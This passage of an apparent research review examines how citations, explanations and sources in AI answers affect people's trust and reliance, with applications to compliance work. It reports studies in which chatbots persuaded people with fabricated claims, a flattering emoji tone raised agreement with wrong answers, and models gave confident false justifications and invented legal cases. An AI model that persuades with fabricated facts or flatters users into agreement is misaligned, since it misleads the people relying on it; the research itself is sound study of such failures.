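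Noticing that a citation was random did not make participants trust the following answers less. If the same holds in an office, an employee who catches the assistant citing the wrong article would correct that answer and go on trusting the next one.

### Why the two studies differ on quality

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw citations | 785 | 197 |
| Questions | Nine fixed queries, mostly about policy | Ten of each participant's own |
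| Bad citations | One link in each of three summaries | Every link in every answer |
| Who saw them | Everyone in the link group, alongside good ones | 87 people, who saw no good ones |
| Trust scale | Average of five items, 1 to 7 | One slider, 1 to 10 |
| Effect of citations | +0.09 | +0.39 |
| Further effect of bad citations | −0.02, not significant | −0.27 |

The bad citations in the second study were much worse. Participants given random citations saw only those for ten questions in a row, whereas a summary with one broken link in the first study still had its good links. The links in the second study were also easier to inspect, because participants only had to move the mouse. If these differences explain the results, both results are right, and citation quality matters only when it is bad enough for people to notice.

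Checking does not seem to explain the whole penalty, though. Suppose checking a random citation lowered an answer's rating from 8.1, about the average for answers with citations, to the 7.55 that checked answers received. People checked about a tenth of the answers, so the overall average would fall by only 0.06 points, less than a quarter of the 0.27 penalty. Participants could not see where a link led without hovering, and checking one answer did not lower their trust in later ones, so it is unclear how those who did not check could have known that their citations were random.

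A likelier explanation for much of the gap is that the 87 people with random citations happened to be less trusting than the 110 with valid ones. Groups of that size can easily differ by a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Li and Aral avoided this problem by comparing each person's ratings of summaries with and without a bad link. If chance did produce most of the penalty, the results of both studies suggest that people trust text slightly more just because it has citations.

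Interviews gave similar results. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. Participants found answers with citations more trustworthy but felt no need to check the citations. When they did check a fact, they often used the same sources as Copilot. In compliance, using the same source is right if it is the law itself, but it doesn't protect against a search that returned the wrong law.

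### Political answers and changed opinions

The study closest to a replication found no effect of citations. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, analysed ratings by 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative. Each person saw six screenshots of ChatGPT answering a political question. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent and to give either three citations or none.

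Citations made no significant difference to trust in the chatbot's competence or morality, but political agreement did. On a seven-point scale, answers that matched a participant's politics scored 0.55 points higher for competence and 0.97 points higher for morality than answers that opposed them. Moderate answers scored about as high as matching ones.

With 66 people, the study would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as 0.09 points, so it does not contradict the larger experiment. Both studies covered guns, healthcare and immigration, and links did not significantly raise trust on any of the three in the larger one. Compliance questions are rarely political, but staff often hope for a particular answer, such as that a breach needs no notification. If hope affects trust in a similar way to political agreement, it could have a larger effect than citations do.

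Rating an answer as trustworthy is also different from being persuaded by it. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports on two large studies, published in *Science* and *Nature*, in which conversations with chatbots shifted people's views on candidates and policies. The chatbots persuaded people by supplying many factual claims, some of them fabricated. Tailoring the argument to the listener did not explain the effect. This is evidence that a large number of apparent facts persuades people, but it doesn't show whether a claim is more persuasive with a citation than without one.

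Schmidt (2026) found in *Source Credibility and Chatbots* that people often believed false statements by chatbots. A history of errors and the level of trust and expertise affected how often they did. Small cues outside the conversation could change how credible the chatbot seemed. A citation may be such a cue, but the dissertation does not isolate its effect.

In a small pilot reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people obscure quiz questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer linked either to a page that supported it or to an unrelated page, and some answers began with "I'm not sure". Participants could open the source before deciding whether to adopt the answer.

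| Situation | Adopted, matching citation | Adopted, unrelated citation |
|---|---|---|
| No expression of doubt | 63% | 60% |
| Answer begins "I'm not sure" | 57% | 50% |
| Participant opened the source | 58% | 16% |

People adopted answers with unrelated citations almost as often as answers with matching ones, unless something prompted them to check the source. Those who opened the source mostly rejected the answer if the page was unrelated. An expression of doubt raised the share of sources people opened from 30% to 70%.

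The pattern is plausible, but the figures are unreliable. They imply that when participants didn't open the citation, they adopted nearly every answer whose citation was unrelated, but only about 62% of those whose citation matched. The content of links they hadn't opened can't have caused that difference. With six participants, it may come from a few people's habits or from how the researchers averaged the results.

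A larger experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, which the next section examines.

### Votes by the public and by researchers

Other evidence comes from thousands of votes, some by experts, on websites where people compare two answers and pick the better one. The votes are not trust ratings, and nobody assigned the citations at random.

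*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from the public on answers by AI systems with web search. A language model then judged whether the citations in about 800 of the conversations supported the claims beside them. Answers with more supporting citations won more often, and so did answers with more irrelevant ones, with almost identical strengths of association (0.285 and 0.273, where zero means none). This looks like the same indifference to quality, but answers that cover more probably contain more citations of both kinds, and voters liked long answers.

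Researchers voted differently in *SciArena* (2025), which applied the same method to 20,832 votes on scientific questions. The 102 researchers each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training for the task. Supporting citations were again associated with winning (0.155), but irrelevant or contradicting ones were associated with losing (−0.154). The number of citations made little difference.

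Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes with more statistical controls in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They found that researchers preferred answers with a wider variety of sources but fewer citations. In a separate set of 169 votes by annotators with or studying for doctorates, answers did worse when the citation numbers in the text did not match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch without opening the sources, so this result does not show that the experts read them. Hou and colleagues warn that experts, too, judge citations by shortcuts.

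Experts can also notice the subtler problem of a real citation that doesn't support the claim. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), researchers talked through their thoughts while using AI. One who knew the subject said of a reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

Readers without such knowledge can still judge well if they are given accurate information about an answer's sources. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 paid online workers pairs of answers in which one was better, first without and then with information about sources or missing topics. The workers found the better answer more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 once they had the information. That information was always accurate, and a notice told them when an answer had no sources.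 An assistant that wrongly cites Article 33 gives no such notice, because it hasn't detected the error. Six of the workers made 60% of the judgments, so the result depends largely on a few people.

### Trust ratings and compliance staff

Neither of the two main experiments included compliance staff or questions about regulations, and participants lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer. Applying the results to a compliance office therefore takes some guesswork, and the guesses differ for two kinds of user.

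A specialist who works with data protection law every week is in much the same position as the researchers who voted on science answers. Links also had a weaker effect on graduates, which suggests that specialists would be less impressed by the presence of a citation alone. But the researchers were judging answers in their own fields, with no other task to finish, and a specialist who handles questions from ten countries will often be working outside their own field.

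An employee in sales or personnel who asks the assistant because they don't know the rules is more like the public. For them, the best available estimate is that a citation adds a little trust whether or not it is correct. The effect could be larger than in the experiments, because a reference to a numbered article looks more official than a link to a news site and because the employer chose the tool. It could also be smaller, because a wrong answer could get the company fined. No study described here measures these influences.

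Whether a small rise in trust changes what someone does depends on how much trust they need before acting. A rise from 7.7 to 8.1 out of 10 would lead an employee who acts only on answers they rate 8 or higher to send the letters to customers, but an employee who acts at 6 would have sent them anyway. The experiments did not measure this threshold. Compliance staff may also need a reference for the file regardless of how much they trust the answer, which a trust scale does not capture.

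## Experiments on reliance on right and wrong answers

Researchers can measure reliance directly by mixing wrong answers with right ones and recording which ones people adopt. In an experiment with 308 people, citations mainly reduced adoption of the wrong answers, but the sources were better than those many assistants supply.

### Real sources beside wrong answers

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked each participant eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so most participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI assistant. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a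 paragraph of explanation, and half included links to three sources, with each of the eight combinations appearing once. Participants could follow the links before submitting their own answer.

The table shows how often they submitted the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
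| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources on their own moved both figures in the helpful direction, up by six points for right answers and down by ten for wrong ones. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, as merely persuasive text would. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

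Compliance assistants almost always explain their answers, so the last two rows are the most relevant to them. Adding sources to an explained answer lowered agreement with wrong answers by six points, but more than three quarters of participants still adopted the wrong answer, nearly the same share as with neither explanation nor sources. The explanation cancelled most of the protection that sources gave on their own.

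Leaving out the explanation would reduce over-reliance further, but it would also lead people to reject more right answers. On these figures, once an assistant is right more than about 57% of the time, people who get both an explanation and sources end up with more correct answers than people who get sources alone. A department that fears one wrong notification more than several needless queries might still prefer sources alone.

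Sources also made participants more confident in their own answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.43 with sources and 4.92 without. Some of that confidence was justified, since some participants had read the sources and rejected Theta's answer. But 68% had adopted the wrong answer, and the average does not separate the two groups.

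People opened at least one source for about a quarter of the answers that included sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't and 19.5% when the answer had no sources. So people sided with Theta more often than not, even after opening a source that probably contradicted it. Participants chose whether to click, and careful people may both click more and answer better, so the gap probably overstates the effect of clicking.

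The results depend on how the researchers obtained the sources. They asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why Theta's answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong, and used three of the links it returned. They found that the linked pages were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. A reader told that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil could therefore find, linked beside the claim, population tables showing that the share is about half.

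Citations in compliance answers will often help less. An employee who reads Article 33 can see that "inform individuals within 72 hours" is wrong, because the article's deadline is for notifying the regulator, but the article does not cover what the company owes its customers. In the encrypted laptop example, reading Article 34(1) would not even reveal the error.

No one in the experiment saw broken links, irrelevant pages or pages that supported a wrong answer, so its results don't show how such citations affect reliance. Kim and colleagues presume that bad sources would not help and suspect that such sources could make an answer look more trustworthy. The trust experiments in the previous section fill only part of this gap. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, varied link quality, but they measured trust and did not vary whether the answer was right.

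Before the main experiment, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source", which describes a faithful citation. A user who assumes that every citation is faithful has less reason to open one, and cannot tell when the system added a citation after writing the answer.

### Source passages and model explanations

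Since few people follow links, a designer might bring the checking material to the user. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of doing this. They gave 162 US adults three news articles about threatened animals and 15 facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from them, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants marked each one correct or incorrect with the help of one aid:

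- the whole article as a PDF
- the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted fact in a keyword search
- a paragraph in which a language model explained why the fact was correct

The last two columns of the table follow from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the facts were wrong.

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments that were correct | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted |
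|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 86% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | about 84% | about 19% |
| Model explanation | 25 | 81% | about 98% | about 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who read the explanation were much faster. But they accepted nearly everything and were significantly worse than either of the other groups at catching wrong facts, which average accuracy alone would not have shown. They also trusted the AI that had extracted the facts more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 and 4.3), though they did not rate the explanation itself as any more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the passages.

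The experiment's design was unfavorable to explanations. The researchers instructed the model to justify whatever fact it received, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, which gave participants some reason to defer to it. The same model had actually produced the facts. The result shows what happens when people mistake a justification for a check. A model that tried to find errors would presumably do better, but the judge models described earlier also gave confident false reasons for accepting bad citations.

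People who saw the passages accepted too few facts, 65% when 70% were right. The shortfall was largest for facts that listed or summarised several points, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain everything needed to confirm them. Participants seem to have rejected what they could not confirm. Readers of the whole article were the most accurate on these facts, but not significantly more accurate than the passage readers. In compliance work, an incomplete passage could also lead people to accept a wrong answer. For example, a passage that contains the duty in Article 34 but not its encryption exception would appear to confirm the wrong conclusion about the laptop. An article of law is usually much shorter than a news story, so an assistant could show all of it.

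An explanation can help people spot a wrong answer if its flaws are visible. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then gave figures that come to about half. People agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. They did not need a link to notice the contradictions, but an assistant's better-written mistakes will not contain them.

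Citations can also point to the system's own work. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about data and links each claim to the analysis steps and results behind it. In online experiments, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the underlying program code. The researchers suggest that the steps and results were easier to read than code. The experiments measured perceived accuracy, not adoption, but as with the passages, people judged better when they could read something that might contradict the claim.

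### Getting people to look

Almost all participants in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) looked at the evidence. In the study, 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, with two evidence documents one click away on the same page. Three groups of about 70 people each saw a different kind of commentary: reasons for the verdict, reasons for the system's uncertainty, or only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants had five minutes per claim and could either use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

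In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues' participants adopted wrong answers 77% of the time when the answers came with explanations and sources. The 36% and 77% are not comparable, because Warren and colleagues offered the option of more research, which let people reject a verdict without committing to the opposite one. Everyone in the Warren experiment had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced reliance on wrong verdicts.

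In this experiment, only 55% and 57% of people in the groups that read reasons opened every document, against 83% in the group that did not. Yet the groups with reasons did not use wrong verdicts significantly more often (39% for verdict reasons, 32% for uncertainty reasons and 36% for neither). These explanations quoted evidence that was shown right beside them, whereas in the experiment by Irons and colleagues the explanation replaced the source, so people had nothing to compare it with. A model's explanation therefore seems less dangerous when it guides people through a text on the same page than when it replaces the text.

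The researchers left source names out of the documents and said that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants complained about the missing names, and some looked for other signs of quality, most often statistics. A precise figure in a regulation, such as 72 hours, might reassure employees in the same way, whether or not it answers their question.

Office workers have to decide for themselves when to check a chatbot's answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, follow its links, press a button for a Google search or use anything else. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

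Most people either always checked or never did. Not counting chatbots and AI summaries, 82 participants visited web pages for all six questions, and 63 visited none. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether they checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited.

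Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate, probably largely because of how the researchers built the test. They wrote five of the questions so that online sources conflicted, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The right answer was 2009, for France, but the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. People could easily find support for the wrong answer if they searched for it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the sources mostly contradicted the wrong answers.

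In compliance, an employee might similarly search for "data breach 72 hours" and find many pages that mention the figure. Matching those words would not show that the deadline is for notifying the regulator. The employee would learn that by reading the legal article to see who must inform whom.

People who tended to consult other AI tools gave more accurate answers, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to verify what an assistant says. But individuals did no better on questions where they used such tools more than usual, so the result may reflect the kind of person who consults several tools. Asking the same assistant again is an even weaker check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted misinformation in a chatbot's replies and logged how 77 people used the replies for quizzes, summaries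 and travel plans. Some of the people who relied on the chatbot most hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but eventually accepted the misinformation.

Yazan and colleagues also tested the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants got a version that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". This group agreed with wrong answers more often, with roughly twice the odds after adjusting for other factors, but was no more or less likely to check. Only seven people mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot.

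### Lower trust without more editing

An aid can make people more doubtful without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an AI answer and its source papers into single claims and matches them. The tool marks claims in the answer that have no support and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. Few other aids show omissions. This feature would suit compliance well, since it could in principle flag an answer that leaves out the exception for encrypted data.

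The researchers tested it with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, the US space agency. Each participant revised two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about missions to Mars. For one draft they used PaperTrail, and for the other an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Trust in the AI averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a significant difference. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

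Reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The score excludes common words such as "the". Someone who changed 38 of the 150 remaining words in a draft without altering its length would score about 0.75. Scores averaged 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, so people who trusted the AI less did not edit more.

Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants found PaperTrail significantly harder to use. Compliance staff with a queue of questions are under similar time pressure, so they may not use an aid that takes longer to use than the answer takes to read.

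The measure does not distinguish good edits from bad ones, though, which weakens the finding. A participant who checked every claim, found no problems and left the draft alone would score the same as one who checked nothing. Rewriting a correct sentence would count as less reliance, while correcting a single wrong number would barely change the score. The experiment shows that people changed about as much text as before, but not whether they accepted as many errors. With 26 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

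### Wrong answers with convincing citations

To separate the effect of a citation from that of the answer, researchers would have to show people the same answers, some right and some wrong, each randomly paired with a source that seems to support it, contradicts it or covers another subject. No experiment of useful size appears to have done this. The pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park varied both the answer and the citation but had only six participants. Other experiments vary what accompanies a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on wrong AI advice, lists expressions of doubt, explanations, sources and disclaimers among the additions tested.

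The closest substitute comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and sources, marked whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

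That gain cannot be credited to the citations, because nobody saw CORA's answers without them. The more useful results come from the cases where CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right. These results cover all four combinations of right or wrong answers with good or bad citations. The physicians judged the quality of the citations.

| CORA's answer | Physician's view of the sources | Cases | Result |
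|---|---|---|---|
| Right | At least one supports it | 121 | 77% switched to CORA's answer |
| Right | None supports it | 50 | 34% switched to CORA's answer |
| Wrong | At least one supports it | 23 | 65% gave up a correct answer |
| Wrong | None supports it | 25 | 8% gave up a correct answer |

Every answer these physicians saw had citations, so the presence of citations can't explain why their responses differed. Nearly all of them kept their own answer when the sources seemed not to support a wrong one, but two thirds abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Citations can therefore protect experts who read them and see that they don't support a wrong answer, but they do the most harm when they seem to support it.

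The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the comparison is not a true experiment. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources generously, which would produce the same pattern. The sample for wrong answers is also small, although the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The researchers made everyone assess the sources, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened one. Ordinary users who skip this step would lose the protection that a visibly bad citation gives.

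Relying on CORA's answer when a source supported it was still reasonable. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Chanda and colleagues stress the danger of false reliance, but physicians more often made the opposite mistake. They failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 cases and switched from their own right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so physicians would have scored higher if they had always followed it.

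A compliance department cannot simply copy that policy, because its assistant's accuracy on its own questions is usually unknown and the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. The 23 cases in the third row resemble the encrypted laptop case. An employee who rightly thought no letter was needed could open Article 34(1), find the citation sound and abandon the right answer.

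## Studies of lawyers, law students and the public using cited answers

In most of the experiments above, researchers wrote the questions, planted the wrong answers and recorded what people did with them. Studies closer to everyday use have less of that control. In one, law students did legal assignments with and without AI. Others used mouse logs, saved conversations, online posts, a survey and interviews, and how much checking they found depends a good deal on how they measured it.

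### Law students with and without a citing tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that 127 students took part and that working lawyers helped develop the six assignments. These included an email to a client, a legal memo, a contract and an analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

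Each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. Vincent AI, then a product of the legal publisher vLex, is a RAG tool that lets users check its output against legal sources. OpenAI's o1-preview was a general-purpose reasoning model, which plans a response before writing it.

According to the trial's registration in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), three groups of students rotated through the three conditions, so each assignment had students working under all of them. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and the average was the quality score. Productivity was the quality score divided by the students' self-reported working time in minutes.

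The table's figures come from the working paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve Work Quality and Efficiency* (2025), except the count for students without AI, which comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025). Gains are relative to working without AI.

| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality, on four of six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% | – |
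| Less time, on five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% | – |
| Higher productivity, on five of six assignments | 38–115% | 34–140% | – |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The published abstract gives the productivity gains as 50% to 130%. Most of the gain comes from speed. Calculated from group averages, the productivity gain would be only about 83% even for an assignment that combined Vincent's largest quality gain with its largest time saving. The reported maximum is higher, presumably because the researchers calculated a ratio for each student first, which lets a few very fast submissions raise the average. Under this measure, a student who spent 15 minutes opening sources and found nothing wrong would also score lower than one who never looked.

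The quality gains came mainly from clarity, organization and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview improved accuracy on the assignment that students could complete from a single supplied document. The tool that retrieved and cited law made the students' work read better but did not clearly make it more accurate, so anyone who treats polish as a sign of accuracy could trust such work too much.

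An earlier trial suggests that better tools made some difference. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students GPT-4 and found large, consistent gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. The weakest students improved most.

If all 127 students finished, each condition produced 254 assignments. The hallucination rate was then between one and two per hundred assignments both with Vincent (three hallucinations) and without AI (four), and about four per hundred with o1-preview (11). The difference between three and four is too small to be meaningful. If Vincent and o1-preview had the same true rate and each hallucination were an independent event, a gap as large as the one between three and 11 would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

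The counts exclude any invented cases that students spotted and deleted before submitting their work. Three hallucinations could therefore mean that Vincent seldom made mistakes or that students caught most of them. The Stanford rates for other tools don't show which is right, because those questions were harder and the grading was stricter.

vLex's chief strategy officer, Ed Walters, said that the study "adds proof that Vincent's transparency safeguards protect users from hallucinated sources". The trial cannot prove this, because it compared whole products. According to the registration, Vincent ran on GPT-4o, an older kind of model than o1-preview. It also had a legal database, links to its sources and ready-made prompts that o1-preview lacked. Any of these could explain the difference in hallucinations. To measure the effect of the links, the researchers would have had to give some students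 Vincent with its citations and others the same answers with the citations hidden. The registered outcomes were quality, time and productivity, which do not include how often students opened a source.

There are smaller reasons for caution too. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their tools, although neither paid for the research. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended, so the registration does not show that they chose their outcomes before seeing the results. The registration lists a planned sample of 153, but the working paper covers 127 students, and *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, by Clio, the company that now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version.

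### What users do after an answer arrives

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) tested whether people look at references by having 12 undergraduates use nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The students asked each system set questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had to judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers did not mention references, but recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on them.

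Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest engagement, with about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference, even though their task was to judge accuracy. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including with systems that cited poorer sources.

The researchers had separately graded 1,517 references from the nine systems on criteria such as relevance and accuracy. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.5 out of 20, and those of Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 11.7. The number of references ranged from about two per answer for DeepSeek to exactly ten every time for Claude. The researchers suspect that Claude's number is a fixed setting. Readers can't use a constant number of references to judge how well the sources support a particular answer.

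Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, and none of the questions were about law. But the low rates match the laboratory experiments, in which people opened sources for at most a quarter of answers unless the evidence was on the same page.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of real conversations. They kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user was responding to something checkable, and used a language model to sort the replies into checking, challenging and accepting. If a chatbot says that applications close on Friday, a user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging, and one who moves on is accepting.

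Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. The true share could be higher or lower. One person reviewed samples of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed. The collections also don't record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so someone who read the official notice in another window and found the answer correct would count as accepting it. Users who read an answer and left don't appear in the data.

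Much of this doubt came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged about 71% or more of the answers. This resembles the laboratory finding that most people verified either every answer or none.

Nearly 32% of answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because a small audit found that only two thirds of the wording detected as an appeal to authority really was one. The saved conversations had also lost some of their sources. On Perplexity, 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no link or source in the released records, so users may have seen links that were missing from the researchers' data.

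Users were more likely to question answers in which a web address survived. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high as for other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high, after adjusting for topic, length, platform and similar factors. If links simply made people more likely to agree, these ratios should have been lower than for other answers. But it is unclear whether links gave users something to question or users who already had doubts asked for links.

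In the six-person pilot described earlier, expressions of uncertainty seemed to prompt people to open sources. Here they were only weakly associated with checking. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high when the answer expressed uncertainty. Both results can be right, because asking a chatbot to defend itself differs from opening a source.

### People acting on legal advice from chatbots

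The conversations above covered subjects from software to schoolwork. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems between January 2023 and January 2026. Debt and consumer disputes were the most common subject, followed by family matters and housing. Three quarters of the posters had the AI draft a document, such as a demand letter or a court filing, and 90% mentioned ChatGPT.

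Only 17.3% of the posts described independent checking, which the researchers counted as comparing several AI models, consulting legal sources or asking a professional. Fifteen of the roughly 27 posts that reported any checking described comparing models. This is a weaker test than reading the law because two models can agree on the same wrong rule. In 19.6% of discussions, the poster brought the AI's advice to Reddit in time for the replies to affect what they did next. At least 63% of posts reported neither.

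That figure is an upper limit on how much advice went unchecked, as Owens and colleagues acknowledge, because people may check without mentioning it. The posters also chose to tell their stories, and those who succeeded may have been more eager to do so. The study does not record whether the AI's answers contained citations, so it is evidence about checking legal advice in general.

The posts suggest that legal references can persuade people other than the user. One poster reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter citing the relevant law. Several others said that a lawyer-like letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. The effect did not seem to depend on whether the legal argument was sound. Favourable outcomes were more common when the opponent was an individual without a lawyer (50% of 18 posts) than when the opponent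 had one (26% of 31). Lawyers may recognise a weak letter, but disputes that involve them are probably also harder to win. A company could also receive such a letter, and whoever opens it has the same reason to look up the cited rule as an employee reading an assistant's answer.

Reddit users who asked for a check did not always get a legal assessment. In the legal forums, 66% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, but posts averaged only 2.5 replies. In forums about AI products, posts averaged 38 replies, of which 11% discussed the substance and a third were off topic.

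### What students and lawyers say about checking

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 undergraduate law students in India. Four in five had come across a case that an AI system had invented, and 42% had done so several times. Just over half (52.6%) said they "sometimes" checked AI citations against a recognised database of law reports. Students who had come across several invented cases averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of checking, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none.

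The researchers suggest that students learn to check citations after being caught out by an invented one, though they note that a single survey cannot establish this. It is at least as likely that students find invented citations because they check. Students usually discover that a case is invented by looking it up, so those who rarely check will find few. Some of the 21% who said they had never met an invented citation have probably seen several without noticing.

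In the survey, 81.6% of the students knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, but 52.6% checked only sometimes. At least a third of the students therefore knew the risk and still did not check regularly. Most (71.1%) had received no formal training in using AI ethically.

Even a student who always looked up the cases would miss some errors. John and colleagues also tested three AI systems on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law. Perplexity stated that a buyer had to give a breaching seller a "7-day cure period" before hiring someone else to do the work, when the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. Reading the section would reveal that mistake, but searching a database for invented cases would not. Students also could not rely on the systems' confidence ratings to decide when to check. Meta AI gave 19 wrong verdicts and rated its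 confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for every one. The instructions probably encouraged this by requiring each system to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

Practising lawyers describe stricter habits. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* is based on interviews with 17 people who work or have worked in public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. All stressed that a human must verify AI output. One uses the tools to start research and find the right vocabulary, and always checks the citations. Another predicted that colleagues short of time would accept answers unverified unless a rule required them to check.

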